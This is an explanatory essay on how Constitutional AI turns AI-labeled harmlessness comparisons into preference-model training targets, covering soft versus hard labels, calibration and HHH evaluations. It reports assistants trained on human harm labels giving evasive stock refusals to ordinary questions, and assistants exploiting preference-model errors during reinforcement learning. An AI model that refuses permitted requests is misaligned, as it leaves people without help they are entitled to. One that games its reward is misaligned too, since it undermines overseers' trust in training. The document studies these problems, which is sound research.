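# AI-Labeled Harmlessness Comparisons in Constitutional AI

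## Preference models and the problem with human harmlessness labels

Constitutional AI is a method for training language-model assistants to avoid harmful answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced it in December 2022. Before then, Anthropic had paid people to read pairs of answers and mark the more harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave that job to a language model, called the feedback model, which chose between the two answers by following a short written instruction, called a principle. The full set of principles is the constitution. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

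A harmlessness comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response is less harmful. Comparisons affect the assistant only through a preference model, which is trained on them and then used in place of the labeler many thousands of times. A slight tendency in the labels can therefore become a strong one in the assistant, which is roughly what happened to the assistant that Anthropic trained on human labels in early 2022.

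### How comparisons become a reward

A preference model (many papers call it a reward model) is a language model with a different output. An ordinary language model outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The preference models trained in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) output a single number at the end of a conversation, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better final response.

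That number means nothing by itself. Nobody tells the model during training that some answer deserves a 2.3; the data contain only pairs, so only the difference between two scores matters. Call the first response's score minus the second's the score gap. The usual way to turn a gap into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

P(first better) = sigmoid(score gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score gap))

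The probability that a preference model assigns to one response being preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Human comparisons usually come with a hard label, meaning that the target probability is simply 1 or 0: this response won, that one lost. For such a label the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. Askell and colleagues wrote it as

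loss = log(1 + e^(score of loser − score of winner))

Suppose the preference model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a 73 percent chance of being better. If the worker preferred A, the loss is 0.31. If the worker preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, eventually putting B ahead. The gradient in this case is nearly three times as large as when the worker preferred A.

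One property of this formula matters later. The loss on a hard label never quite reaches zero. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 cuts it from 0.31 to 0.05, and widening it further cuts it again, even if the worker found the choice a near coin-flip. What holds the gap in check is disagreement among labels. If workers prefer the first response in 73 of 100 similar pairs, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and the model ends up with a sensible probability although no single label contained one. (Constitutional AI can supply that probability outright, as a soft label between 0 and 1.)

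During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the preference model is trained on human labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the raw score as the reward, minus a very small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They admitted that there was "no good reason" to use the score unaltered except that earlier work had done so, and guessed that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.

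No person reads the responses during this stage, so the assistant can learn to exploit the preference model's errors. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants against one model and compared its scores with the other's. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the model used in training were higher, as one would expect if the assistants had started to exploit that model's peculiarities.

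### Two kinds of data

In 2021, Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and wrote a set of comparisons by hand to test for those qualities. Their assistant was a language model given a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations. They also studied preference models in preparation for reinforcement learning. They found that preference models did much better than imitation of good examples on tasks where quality comes in degrees, and that first training a preference model on public data (Stack Exchange votes, Reddit comments and reverted Wikipedia vandalism) reduced the number of human comparisons it needed afterwards.

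The human comparisons came in the April 2022 paper, the one on human feedback. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork and had them chat with Anthropic's models. At every turn the worker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from that choice. There were two versions of the task:

- For helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or for help with a piece of text, and picked the more helpful and honest response.
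- For harmlessness data, workers did what the field calls red teaming. They tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, such as abusive language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response.

The second instruction makes no formal difference to training a preference model for harmlessness, because the response that the worker did not pick counts as the winner. Bai and colleagues chose it because they wanted workers to elicit the most harmful responses they could. This suited other research at Anthropic, which was published as *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) with a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

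The April team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences. Every remaining comparison became a hard label of equal weight.

Keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate made it possible to measure how badly they conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. This makes sense because the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also close to the most harmful. Preference models trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger models learned the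 mixture better and were less sensitive to its exact proportions.

Anthropic compared whole assistants using Elo, the rating system from chess, with scores fitted to how often crowdworkers preferred one assistant's responses to another's. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. A 100-point lead means a 64 percent win rate, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.57 on a preference model's scale.

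The human harmlessness labels did reduce harm. On these comparisons, the assistant trained on both kinds of labels (the HH RLHF model, for "helpful and harmless") was much less harmful than the one trained on helpfulness labels alone (the helpful RLHF model), though somewhat less helpful. In the red-teaming study, which covered models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, those trained with RLHF for both qualities became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types of model showed no such trend.

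### Why the assistant learned to refuse

Assistants trained on human harmlessness labels often became less harmful by overreacting or refusing to answer. Bai and colleagues reported that, at an earlier stage of the project, many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. A user who expressed any displeasure might be advised to seek therapy. The December paper includes answers from an HH RLHF model trained on labels from the same period. When someone asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this," though it discussed plastic straws and depression at reasonable length. Once a conversation had touched on something objectionable, such an assistant could keep refusing until the end.

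Anthropic calls these responses evasive because they shut down the subject without explaining the objection. A worker might ask for help with a robbery and get two responses, one that plays along a little and one that says "I can't answer that." Instructed to pick the more harmful response, the worker picks the first, and the dataset records the refusal as the better one. The refusal would beat almost any other response too. An assistant can therefore score very well on red-team prompts by learning to recognize harmful requests and reply with one stock sentence, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. The assistant's scores during training fit this account, climbing to the top of the range in the comparison data on red-team prompts but staying in the middle on ordinary prompts. Bai and colleagues expected such an assistant to be "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful",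 which is a reason not to rely too heavily on resistance to attack as a measure of quality.

The data also contained hardly any examples of a better response to the robber, one that would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues called an assistant that could do this a "hostage negotiator". Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the worker was choosing between bad responses in a dialogue that was already harmful. The preference model therefore learned what to avoid, but very little about what a good answer would look like.

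The explanation changed slightly in December. Bai and colleagues wrote in the main text of *Constitutional AI* that workers had chosen the more *harmless* response and had favored evasion in doing so. A footnote gives the instruction to choose the more harmful response as a further possible cause. The April paper describes the interface in detail and reproduces the instructions, so its version is probably the accurate one. I don't think the difference affects the argument much, since under either instruction a flat refusal beats a thoughtful answer that strikes the worker as even slightly risky, and nothing told workers to mark a refusal down for being unhelpful.

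As a stopgap, the April team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For the longer term, they planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers would choose the best available response. They had already tried something close to this, but workers found it confusing to provoke a model into bad behavior while rewarding it for good behavior, and made mistakes.

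### Four motives for a different method

Bai and colleagues gave four motives for Constitutional AI, one of which was to eliminate evasive responses. They wanted an assistant that still declined unethical requests but always engaged with the person and explained why it declined. This motive alone is a weak argument for replacing the human labelers, because the fault lay in their instructions. Anthropic could have written better instructions, or shown finished conversations to a second group of workers who had not taken part in provoking the model.

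The other three motives matter more. Changing the instructions for human workers means collecting the labels again, and RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them. With a feedback model, a developer can change the objective faster by rewriting a sentence and rerunning the labeling. Bai and colleagues also wanted the aims of training to be transparent. Publishing a large set of human labels reveals little about those aims because nobody can read and summarize them all, but a page of principles is short enough for anyone to read.

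Bai and colleagues' most ambitious motive was "scaling supervision", or using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. If models come to match or exceed people at more tasks, human judgment of every output will stop being practical. RLHF had already automated part of this work, since the assistant's reward comes from a preference model rather than directly from a person. They said the supervising model must keep pace with the model it supervises and stay aligned with what people intended. They also conceded that automating supervision decisions could well obscure them, which is in tension with the hope for transparency.

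### The two stages

Constitutional AI starts from a helpful RLHF model, which follows instructions well, including harmful ones. In the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues gave this model a red-team prompt and let it answer. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then asked the same model to critique its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it accordingly. The rewritten answer calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a new principle each time. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the revisions from every round, together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful, and called the result SL-CAI ("SL" for supervised learning). The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed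 most of the harm, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. The stage mainly gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, which reduces the trial and error needed.

Constitutional AI uses AI-labeled comparisons in its second stage. The SL-CAI model writes two responses to each red-team prompt. The feedback model receives the conversation, both responses and one principle as a multiple-choice question, and its answer supplies the label. Bai and colleagues mixed these comparisons with human helpfulness comparisons, trained a single preference model on them, and used its scores as the reward for further training of the SL-CAI model. The result is the RL-CAI model, and the general technique is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Everything after the labeling works as it does in RLHF. It helps that the SL-CAI model both writes the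 pairs and serves as the starting point, because the preference model then scores responses similar to those it was trained on, at least early in training.

Bai and colleagues describe the outcome as a harmless assistant made without any human labels for harm. That is true of the harmlessness comparisons, but people wrote the principles, the worked examples that accompany them and many of the red-team prompts. Some human judgment about harm may also have reached the preference model through the helpfulness labels. For the April paper, Anthropic told its helpfulness workers in detailed instructions that the assistant should politely refuse if someone asked for help with something highly inappropriate, and the workers behind the December helpfulness data may have followed the same guidance.

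## How a pair of responses becomes a training label

A harmlessness label in Constitutional AI is a probability read off a language model. In the basic version of the method, the feedback model never writes a word about the two responses. Bai and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question, measured how likely it was to continue with one letter or the other, and trained the preference model to match that likelihood. (They also tried having the feedback model reason in writing first, which distorts the probabilities and needs a separate fix.)

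### The question

In the earlier example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The SL-CAI model, the assistant fine-tuned on its own revised answers, writes two responses. Response A might decline and explain that using someone's network without permission invades their privacy. Response B might also decline, but add that people who ask such things belong in prison. Neither response helps anybody break in, so the choice depends on tone, and a reader might hesitate over it.

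Bai and colleagues then assembled a single text for the feedback model, with these parts in this order:

1. A few worked examples of the task, each with a prewritten conversation, two responses and a principle, in the same layout as the real question.
2. A line introducing a conversation between a human and an assistant, then the conversation itself.
3. One principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response.
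4. The two responses, labeled (A) and (B).
5. The opening words of an answer, which break off where the letter should come.

The feedback model was usually a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Such a model continues documents and has no strong tendency to follow instructions, so the worked examples, called few-shot examples, establish the answer format. After several questions that each end in a bracketed letter, the model is likely to end the last one the same way.

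Bai and colleagues made one comparison for each of 182,831 red-team prompts, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time. A language model wrote about three-quarters of the prompts.

The SL-CAI model writes the pairs, so they resemble the first responses that the preference model will score. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match helps but did not test it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of AI labels for summaries and dialogue, describes how the preference model goes "stale" as the assistant trains and its responses drift away from the ones in the comparisons. Matching the two at the start delays this problem but does not prevent it. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons from the newest version of the assistant and retraining the preference model on them, which takes a lot of time.

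Using the SL-CAI model to generate the pairs probably has a second advantage. A helpful RLHF model would often have produced two responses that both went along with the request, and a preference model trained on such pairs would learn little about what a good refusal looks like. The human red-team data had the same problem. The SL-CAI model is more likely to produce two attempts at a decent answer. The drawback is that many pairs are close, and a plain 0 or 1 label loses the most information on close pairs.

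### From log-probabilities to a target

For each possible next word fragment, a language model outputs a probability, which programmers usually handle as a logarithm. Suppose the feedback model gives option (A) a log-probability of −0.9 and option (B) a log-probability of −1.6. These correspond to probabilities of 0.41 and 0.20. They add up to only 0.61 because the model also gives some probability to continuations that don't answer the question at all. Bai and colleagues normalized the two numbers, dividing each by their sum:

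p = e^(−0.9) / (e^(−0.9) + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.67

Option (B) gets the remaining 0.33. This comparison has a soft label of 0.67, so the preference model's target is a 67 percent chance that A is the better response.

Only the difference between the two log-probabilities affects the label. Here the difference is 0.7, so the label is sigmoid(0.7) = 0.67. Log-probabilities of −3.9 and −4.6 would give the same label, even though the feedback model would put 97 percent of its probability on something other than an answer. The normalized label doesn't show this, which is another reason to make the format obvious with worked examples.

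Lee and colleagues computed their labels in the same way, using the tokens "1" and "2" for the two options. They considered having the labeler write its verdict in a sentence and extracting the winner, or recording the winner as 1 and the loser as 0. They kept the probabilities because these are simple to calculate and, unlike a record of the winner alone, distinguish a 51 percent preference from a 99 percent one.

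### What a soft label does to the preference model

Write s for the score gap, the preference model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss for a soft label p is

loss = −p · log(sigmoid(s)) − (1 − p) · log(1 − sigmoid(s))

This loss is a weighted average of the hard-label losses for "A won" and "B won", with weights p and 1 − p. Setting p to 1 removes the second term and leaves the ordinary hard-label loss.

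To see where training moves the gap, differentiate with respect to s. The first term contributes −p · (1 − sigmoid(s)) and the second contributes (1 − p) · sigmoid(s). Most of this cancels, leaving

gradient = sigmoid(s) − p

The gradient is the preference model's probability minus the feedback model's probability. It is zero when the two agree, which happens at

s = log(p / (1 − p))

The second derivative, sigmoid(s) · (1 − sigmoid(s)), is always positive, so the loss has no other minimum. In the example, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.7, which is also the difference between the feedback model's two log-probabilities. The two match because normalization applies a sigmoid to that difference, and minimizing the loss inverts the sigmoid. A preference model that fitted every label perfectly would therefore reproduce the feedback model's log-probability difference on every pair.

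Lee and colleagues describe training on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The imitation can't be exact in Constitutional AI because the feedback model receives both responses and a principle, while the preference model receives one response at a time and no principle. The preference model must also give each response a single score that works for every comparison.

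The table compares the soft label from the example with a hard label for the same pair. A negative gradient means training widens the gap in favor of A, and a positive one means training narrows it.

| Score gap | Hard label: loss | Hard label: gradient | Soft label 0.67: loss | Soft label 0.67: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | −0.33 | 0.64 | 0 |
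| 1.5 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.04 | +0.28 |

Training on the hard label always widens the gap between the two responses' scores. With the soft label, a gap of 3 has a higher loss than a gap of 0, so training narrows a gap that large.

The soft-label loss also has a floor, 0.64 in this case, which no preference model can get below. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image-generating models with a passage on reward training, gives the loss in general as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) plus a constant. The constant is the label's entropy, or built-in uncertainty, which is zero for a hard label. A training run on soft labels can therefore have a much higher loss than a run on hard labels without anything being wrong.

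A soft label of 0.67 has the same effect on average as 100 copies of the pair, 67 marked as wins for A and 33 as wins for B. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this equivalence to train a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown to the training data.

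The equivalence also suggests why hard labels might do more damage when they come from a model than when they come from people. Disagreement among workers limits the score gap, but a feedback model might give A a probability of about 67 percent on every one of 100 similar pairs. Rounding would then produce 100 labels favoring A, with no disagreement to limit the gap. Drawing the principles at random restores some of that disagreement. Bai and colleagues describe their hard labels only as 0's and 1's, presumably produced by rounding. If they had instead sampled each label using the feedback model's probabilities, the average target would have been the same as with soft labels, and the labels would have differed only by noise.

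### The argument for soft labels

Bai and colleagues reported that, without chain of thought, soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels", but they gave no table and no Elo scores for an assistant trained on hard labels. They made the claim in a list of strategies that seemed "qualitatively" to lead to more diverse and higher-quality responses, so they probably judged by reading samples. Their report is useful because they ran both versions, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was or whether crowdworkers would have noticed it.

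Their explanation is equally short: they suspected that soft labels worked because the probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The feedback model's normalized probabilities are calibrated. Among the pairs where it gives A 70 percent, A really is the less harmful response about 70 percent of the time.
2. A calibrated probability is the right target for a preference model.
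3. A hard label replaces that probability with 0 or 1, which overstates the case on every uncertain pair. Soft labels should therefore give a better preference model and, through it, a better assistant.

The arithmetic in the third step is sound if the first two hold. Both are less secure than they look.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Most of the support for the first step comes from Kadavath and colleagues, another Anthropic team with several of the same members. They tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on large collections of multiple-choice questions, including general knowledge, logic puzzles and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They grouped the answers by the probability the model assigned them and checked how often each group was right. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size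 and with worked examples in the prompt.

The format mattered a great deal. The model had to see all the options before answering and identify its choice by a letter. Otherwise it could split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. When the team replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Bai and colleagues closely followed the format that worked well when they questioned their feedback model. They used a pretrained model, showed it the options, gave each option a letter and included worked examples.

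These questions had known answers, but whether one refusal is less harmful than another is a different kind of question. Bai and colleagues therefore checked calibration directly by plotting the 52-billion-parameter feedback model's probabilities against its success rate on the HHH comparisons, Anthropic's hand-written test pairs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They called the result "reasonably well-calibrated".

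The plot is evidence, but it is based on little data. Anthropic had written 438 such pairs in total. Ten equal groups would have about 44 pairs each, and chance alone would typically move an observed success rate of 70 percent by about seven points. The plot could show that the probabilities weren't wildly wrong, but it could hardly distinguish good calibration from a moderate bias.

A bigger difficulty is that the test pairs are unlike the training pairs. Researchers wrote each test pair so that one response would be better, and ranked the responses themselves. Each training pair is two samples from one model answering the same prompt, and in many pairs the two may be similar in quality. Calibration on the test pairs therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on the training pairs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a preprint on using language models to pick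 the best of several answers, Landesberg (2026) found that a judge's accuracy rose from 66 percent on pairs that were close in quality to 94 percent on pairs that were far apart. A judge with those accuracies that claimed 80 percent confidence on every pair would look perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of close and distant pairs, but would be overconfident by 14 percentage points on a dataset of close pairs.

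Kadavath and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models whether their own answers were true. This was harder than judging options written by people, either because a model's own answers tend to be near the limit of what it can distinguish or because models are too confident in what they produce. The probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent without worked examples, but improved considerably with them. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model judges responses from the SL-CAI model, which started out as a pretrained model of the same family, so these responses may be about as hard to judge as its own.

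Checking this assumption on all the training pairs would require people to judge which response in each pair was less harmful, and the method was designed to avoid collecting those human labels. But labeling a sample of a few hundred would have taken little work and would have tested the assumption on the pairs used for training.

Calibration also doesn't measure how well a labeler can distinguish better responses from worse ones. A feedback model that answered 50 percent on every pair would be perfectly calibrated if the better response came first half the time, but its labels would be useless for training. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in their largest collection.

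### Labelers that have been trained as assistants

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a helpful and harmless assistant trained with RLHF and found that its probabilities looked very badly calibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the log-probabilities by a "temperature" of 2.5 before normalizing them fixed most of the miscalibration on three different tests. If an assistant's log-probabilities for two options differ by 5, its normalized probability for the favorite is 99.3 percent. Dividing by 2.5 reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

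This result supports using a pretrained feedback model in the basic version of Constitutional AI. It also means the calibration argument may not apply to later AI labelers, most of which have already been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the confidence of language-model judges significantly overstates how often they are right, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this overconfidence as an established problem. Landesberg gives the most useful numbers because he tested the quantity that Constitutional AI uses, the normalized probabilities of the letters A and B. On 490 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 80 or below 20 percent. In the group with the highest probabilities, the judge gave A an average of 98 percent, but A won 61 percent of the time. In the lowest group, the judge gave A an average of 3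 percent, but A won 31 percent of the time.

A soft label of 0.98 trains the preference model toward a score gap of 3.9 between the two responses, while a label of 0.61 would train it toward a gap of 0.45. An overconfident labeler that gives 0.98 when 0.61 is warranted would therefore train the model toward a gap almost nine times too wide, and its soft labels would be nearly the same as hard ones.

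Landesberg's pairs came from general chatbot conversations, and his judge rated overall quality, so the exact figures may not apply to harmlessness. They also don't contradict the 2022 plot, since the model and the prompt were different. But anyone who repeats the 2022 procedure with a modern assistant as the labeler should measure calibration again before relying on it.

There are several possible repairs:

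- Asking for a number. Landesberg also asked the judge outright for the probability that A was better. The average calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.12. He suggests that a model told to output one letter is very sure of its letter even when the choice is wrong, whereas asking for a probability makes it consider the uncertainty.
- Asking twice. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. The uncertainty measure they built from the average was better calibrated than the standard alternatives. Lee and colleagues had already averaged over both orders to reduce the effect of option order on their labels.
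- Correcting the probabilities afterwards. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studies panels of several judges and identifies correction after the fact as the main practical way to get good probabilities from them. Its method fits the correction on comparisons whose right answers are known.

The last repair would bring some human harm labels back into Constitutional AI, though far fewer than RLHF needs. It also can't fix a mistaken preference. Landesberg points out that a correction that rescales scores without reordering them can't change which response ranks higher. A temperature applied to a soft label can narrow or widen the target gap but can't reverse it.

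Soft labels might help even when they are miscalibrated, because any target between 0 and 1 stops the score gap from growing without end. Bai and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Their chain-of-thought labels worked best when they forced every probability to between 40 and 60 percent, and those numbers are hard to defend as accurate estimates. Calibration may be part of why soft labels worked, but some of the benefit probably comes just from limiting the score gap.

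### Is a probability the right target?

Even if the feedback model were perfectly calibrated on every training pair, its labels would give only the probability that A is less harmful than B. They would not directly measure how much less harmful A is, because the model can be nearly certain that A is less harmful even when the difference is small.

If two responses to the wifi request are identical except that one ends with a mild insult, any labeler can be nearly certain which is less harmful. The pair gets a label near 1 and a wide score gap, although the difference hardly matters. Now suppose two responses to someone asking about poisons each contain a different technical detail. One detail may be dangerous and the other useless, but if the labeler can't tell which is which, the pair gets a label near 0.5 and almost no score gap, although choosing wrongly could be far worse.

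The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response over another depends on how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives the standard interpretation, in which the gap between the responses' scores estimates a real but hidden difference in quality. If that were true, the probability would show the size of the difference. The assumption is somewhat plausible for human labels, because people disagree more when responses are closer in quality. But when the label comes from a single feedback model, a probability near one half can mean either that the responses are equally harmful or that the model can't judge them, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

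In reinforcement learning, the assistant's reward depends on the size of the preference model's score. A change that raises the score by 3 brings more reward than one that raises it by 0.5, even if the larger increase reflects an easier judgment rather than a more serious harm.

Landesberg draws the same distinction for a different decision, when to send a judge's choice to a more reliable reviewer. The expected benefit of a review is the probability that the judge was wrong multiplied by the severity of the error. The judge's confidence helps estimate only the first factor. In his data, more confident judgments were very slightly more likely to be right, but confidence was almost useless for finding the cases where a review would be worthwhile.

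Some researchers have tried to teach preference models directly how much better one response is than another. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that reward training should capture the relative "distance" between two responses as well as their order. One common method is to set a margin, the minimum score gap that training requires for a given pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested both soft labels and margins, and found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help a reward model separate similar responses, while a margin helped slightly.

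The objection shows that soft labels don't solve the problem of measuring harm, even under ideal conditions. It doesn't favor hard labels, which contain even less information about how much two responses differ in harm. The strength ratings that Anthropic's workers gave for the April paper could have supplied some of that information.

### Soft and hard labels in later experiments

Later comparisons of the two kinds of label give mixed results, and the reasons for the mixture are informative.

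*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* supports soft labels for noisy data. Reward models trained with them learned less from incorrect and ambiguous preferences and did better on ordinary ones. Flipping labels that were probably wrong had a similar effect. A label that gives the worse response a probability of 0.6 does limited damage, because it trains the model toward a gap of only 0.4 between the two responses' reward scores.

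The clearest result against soft labels comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, the team had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point. The soft label was the share of attempts that reached the right answer. Soft and hard labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after the team filtered out unreliable examples.

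Their explanation is that a correct step often received a label below 1 because the later attempts went wrong, and that eight attempts give only a rough estimate. The soft label measured the chance of eventual success, while the team wanted to know whether the step was correct. The result doesn't transfer directly to harmlessness, because a comparison between two polite refusals isn't right or wrong in the way a proof step is. It is still a good warning that the extra detail in a soft label helps only if the label gives the probability of what it is meant to measure.

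*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports the experiment whose labels most resemble Constitutional AI's. The team produced probabilities from a large Google model in almost the same way as Bai and colleagues and averaged them over both option orders. They also rounded the same probabilities to make hard labels, which isolates the effect of rounding. They trained assistants with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

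The researchers first found that on standard datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, most of the AI probabilities lay between 0.95 and 1, so soft labels hardly matter there. To get more uncertain labels, they built new pairs of responses that were closer in quality.

In these tests, the plain soft-label loss mostly produced worse assistants than hard labels did, though sometimes only slightly. On harmlessness prompts, assistants trained on hard labels beat reference answers 75.4 percent of the time, and those trained on soft labels 75.0 percent. The figures were 86.2 and 83.3 percent on helpfulness prompts, and 83.2 and 76.0 percent on everyday planning tasks. Soft labels did slightly better only on summaries, with 17.2 percent to 16.9. The judge in all these tests was a version of the model that had supplied the labels, so the figures measure how well each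 assistant learned that model's preferences.

The team also tested how well each trained model could *classify* new pairs, which is the job of a preference model, and the results help resolve the apparent contradiction with Bai and colleagues. All the methods did well on planning pairs like those in training, but accuracy with hard labels fell from 94 percent to between 62 and 66 percent on pairs that included answers from other language models. The plain soft-label loss had the best average accuracy. The team concluded that fitting preferences accurately and generating good text are different goals, because a model that closely matches its data can favor a common but mediocre kind of answer.

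Constitutional AI trains one model to learn the preferences and another to write responses. During reinforcement learning, the preference model has to score responses unlike those in its training data. The classification result is probably more relevant to this design, and it agrees with what Bai and colleagues reported.

The team's preferred method instead multiplies the log-probability ratio inside the loss by 2p − 1, so a label of 0.5 has no effect on training. In the ordinary soft-label loss, a label of 0.5 pushes both responses toward the same score, which narrows any existing gap. That is correct if the feedback model is at 50 percent because the two responses are equally harmful. But if the feedback model is at 50 percent because it can't identify which of two technical details is dangerous, leaving the scores alone and letting clearer comparisons determine them is better.

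## How accurately language models judge helpful, honest and harmless comparisons

A label is no use if the feedback model prefers the worse response, however carefully a developer handles the probabilities. To justify using AI feedback, Bai and colleagues first measured how often language models pick the better of two responses. They concluded that large models "may already be approaching the performance of crowdworkers" in identifying and assessing harm. Their results show that larger models judge better. The evidence for the comparison with crowdworkers is much weaker, because Bai and colleagues compared the language models with a preference model, not with people.

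### The HHH comparisons

Askell and colleagues created the test in 2021. They wrote roughly fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, plus a group labeled "other", and the final set had 221 pairs. They marked the response they considered better in each pair, so random guessing would get about half right. They had also written paraphrases of many queries, but dropped them because rewording rarely confused large models.

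In 2021 the models did not give a verdict. For each response a to a query q, Askell and colleagues computed

score = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model writes the response after the query, and P(a) is the probability of the same text without the query. The response with the higher score counted as the model's choice.

A more common method compares the average probability per token (a word or word fragment), but it can favor the worse response when the responses differ greatly in length. Suppose a thoughtful answer of 30 tokens has a log-probability of −60 after the query and −75 without it, while a five-token brush-off has −8 and −12. The brush-off has the higher average per token, at −1.6 against −2. The ratio favors the thoughtful answer, because the query raises its log-probability by 15, compared with only 4 for the brush-off, which could follow almost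 anything. Askell and colleagues found that the choice of measure made a significant difference to their results.

This score measures which response a model is more likely to write, not which one it would pick as a judge. A feedback model has to judge responses, so the 2021 accuracies are only indirect evidence about AI labeling, although the pairs themselves proved useful for testing it.

Larger models did better on the 2021 test. The 4,600-word prompt of example conversations improved accuracy further, including on the harmlessness pairs, although none of the conversations showed an assistant resisting a harmful request. Askell and colleagues did not try to separate good values from general ability when they wrote the pairs, so some of the improvement with size probably comes from better reading and more knowledge.

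The models did best on honesty, which the team found "a bit ironic" because the same models readily made things up in conversation. Askell and colleagues identified a weakness in the honesty comparisons, which is that a response's honesty depends on what the speaker knows. "I'm not sure, you should check a chemistry textbook" is honest from a small model but false modesty from one that knows the answer, yet the test has the same correct choice for both.

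By December 2022, models could judge well over 90 percent of the 221 pairs correctly, which left fewer than 22 errors per model to compare them by. Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder pairs, most of them subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the better response is both harmless and helpful, and the worse one is evasive. Adding these to the 221 easier pairs gives the 438 HHH comparisons.

A combined score can understate how much judges differ on the new pairs, which test subtle harm. If two judges both get 94 percent of the old pairs right, but one gets 80 percent of the new pairs right and the other gets 70, their combined accuracies are 87 and 82 percent. The ten-point difference on the new pairs becomes a five-point difference overall.

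### Two ways to take the test

Bai and colleagues tested two kinds of model on the 438 pairs. The first, a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, scored each response separately and was correct if the better response got the higher score. The second was a language model with no training for the task, either a pretrained model or a helpful RLHF model. It answered a multiple-choice question containing both responses, as the feedback model does when it labels training data.

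The multiple-choice judge has the advantage of comparing the responses directly. But its standard of quality comes from the prompt and pretraining, whereas the preference model was trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices.

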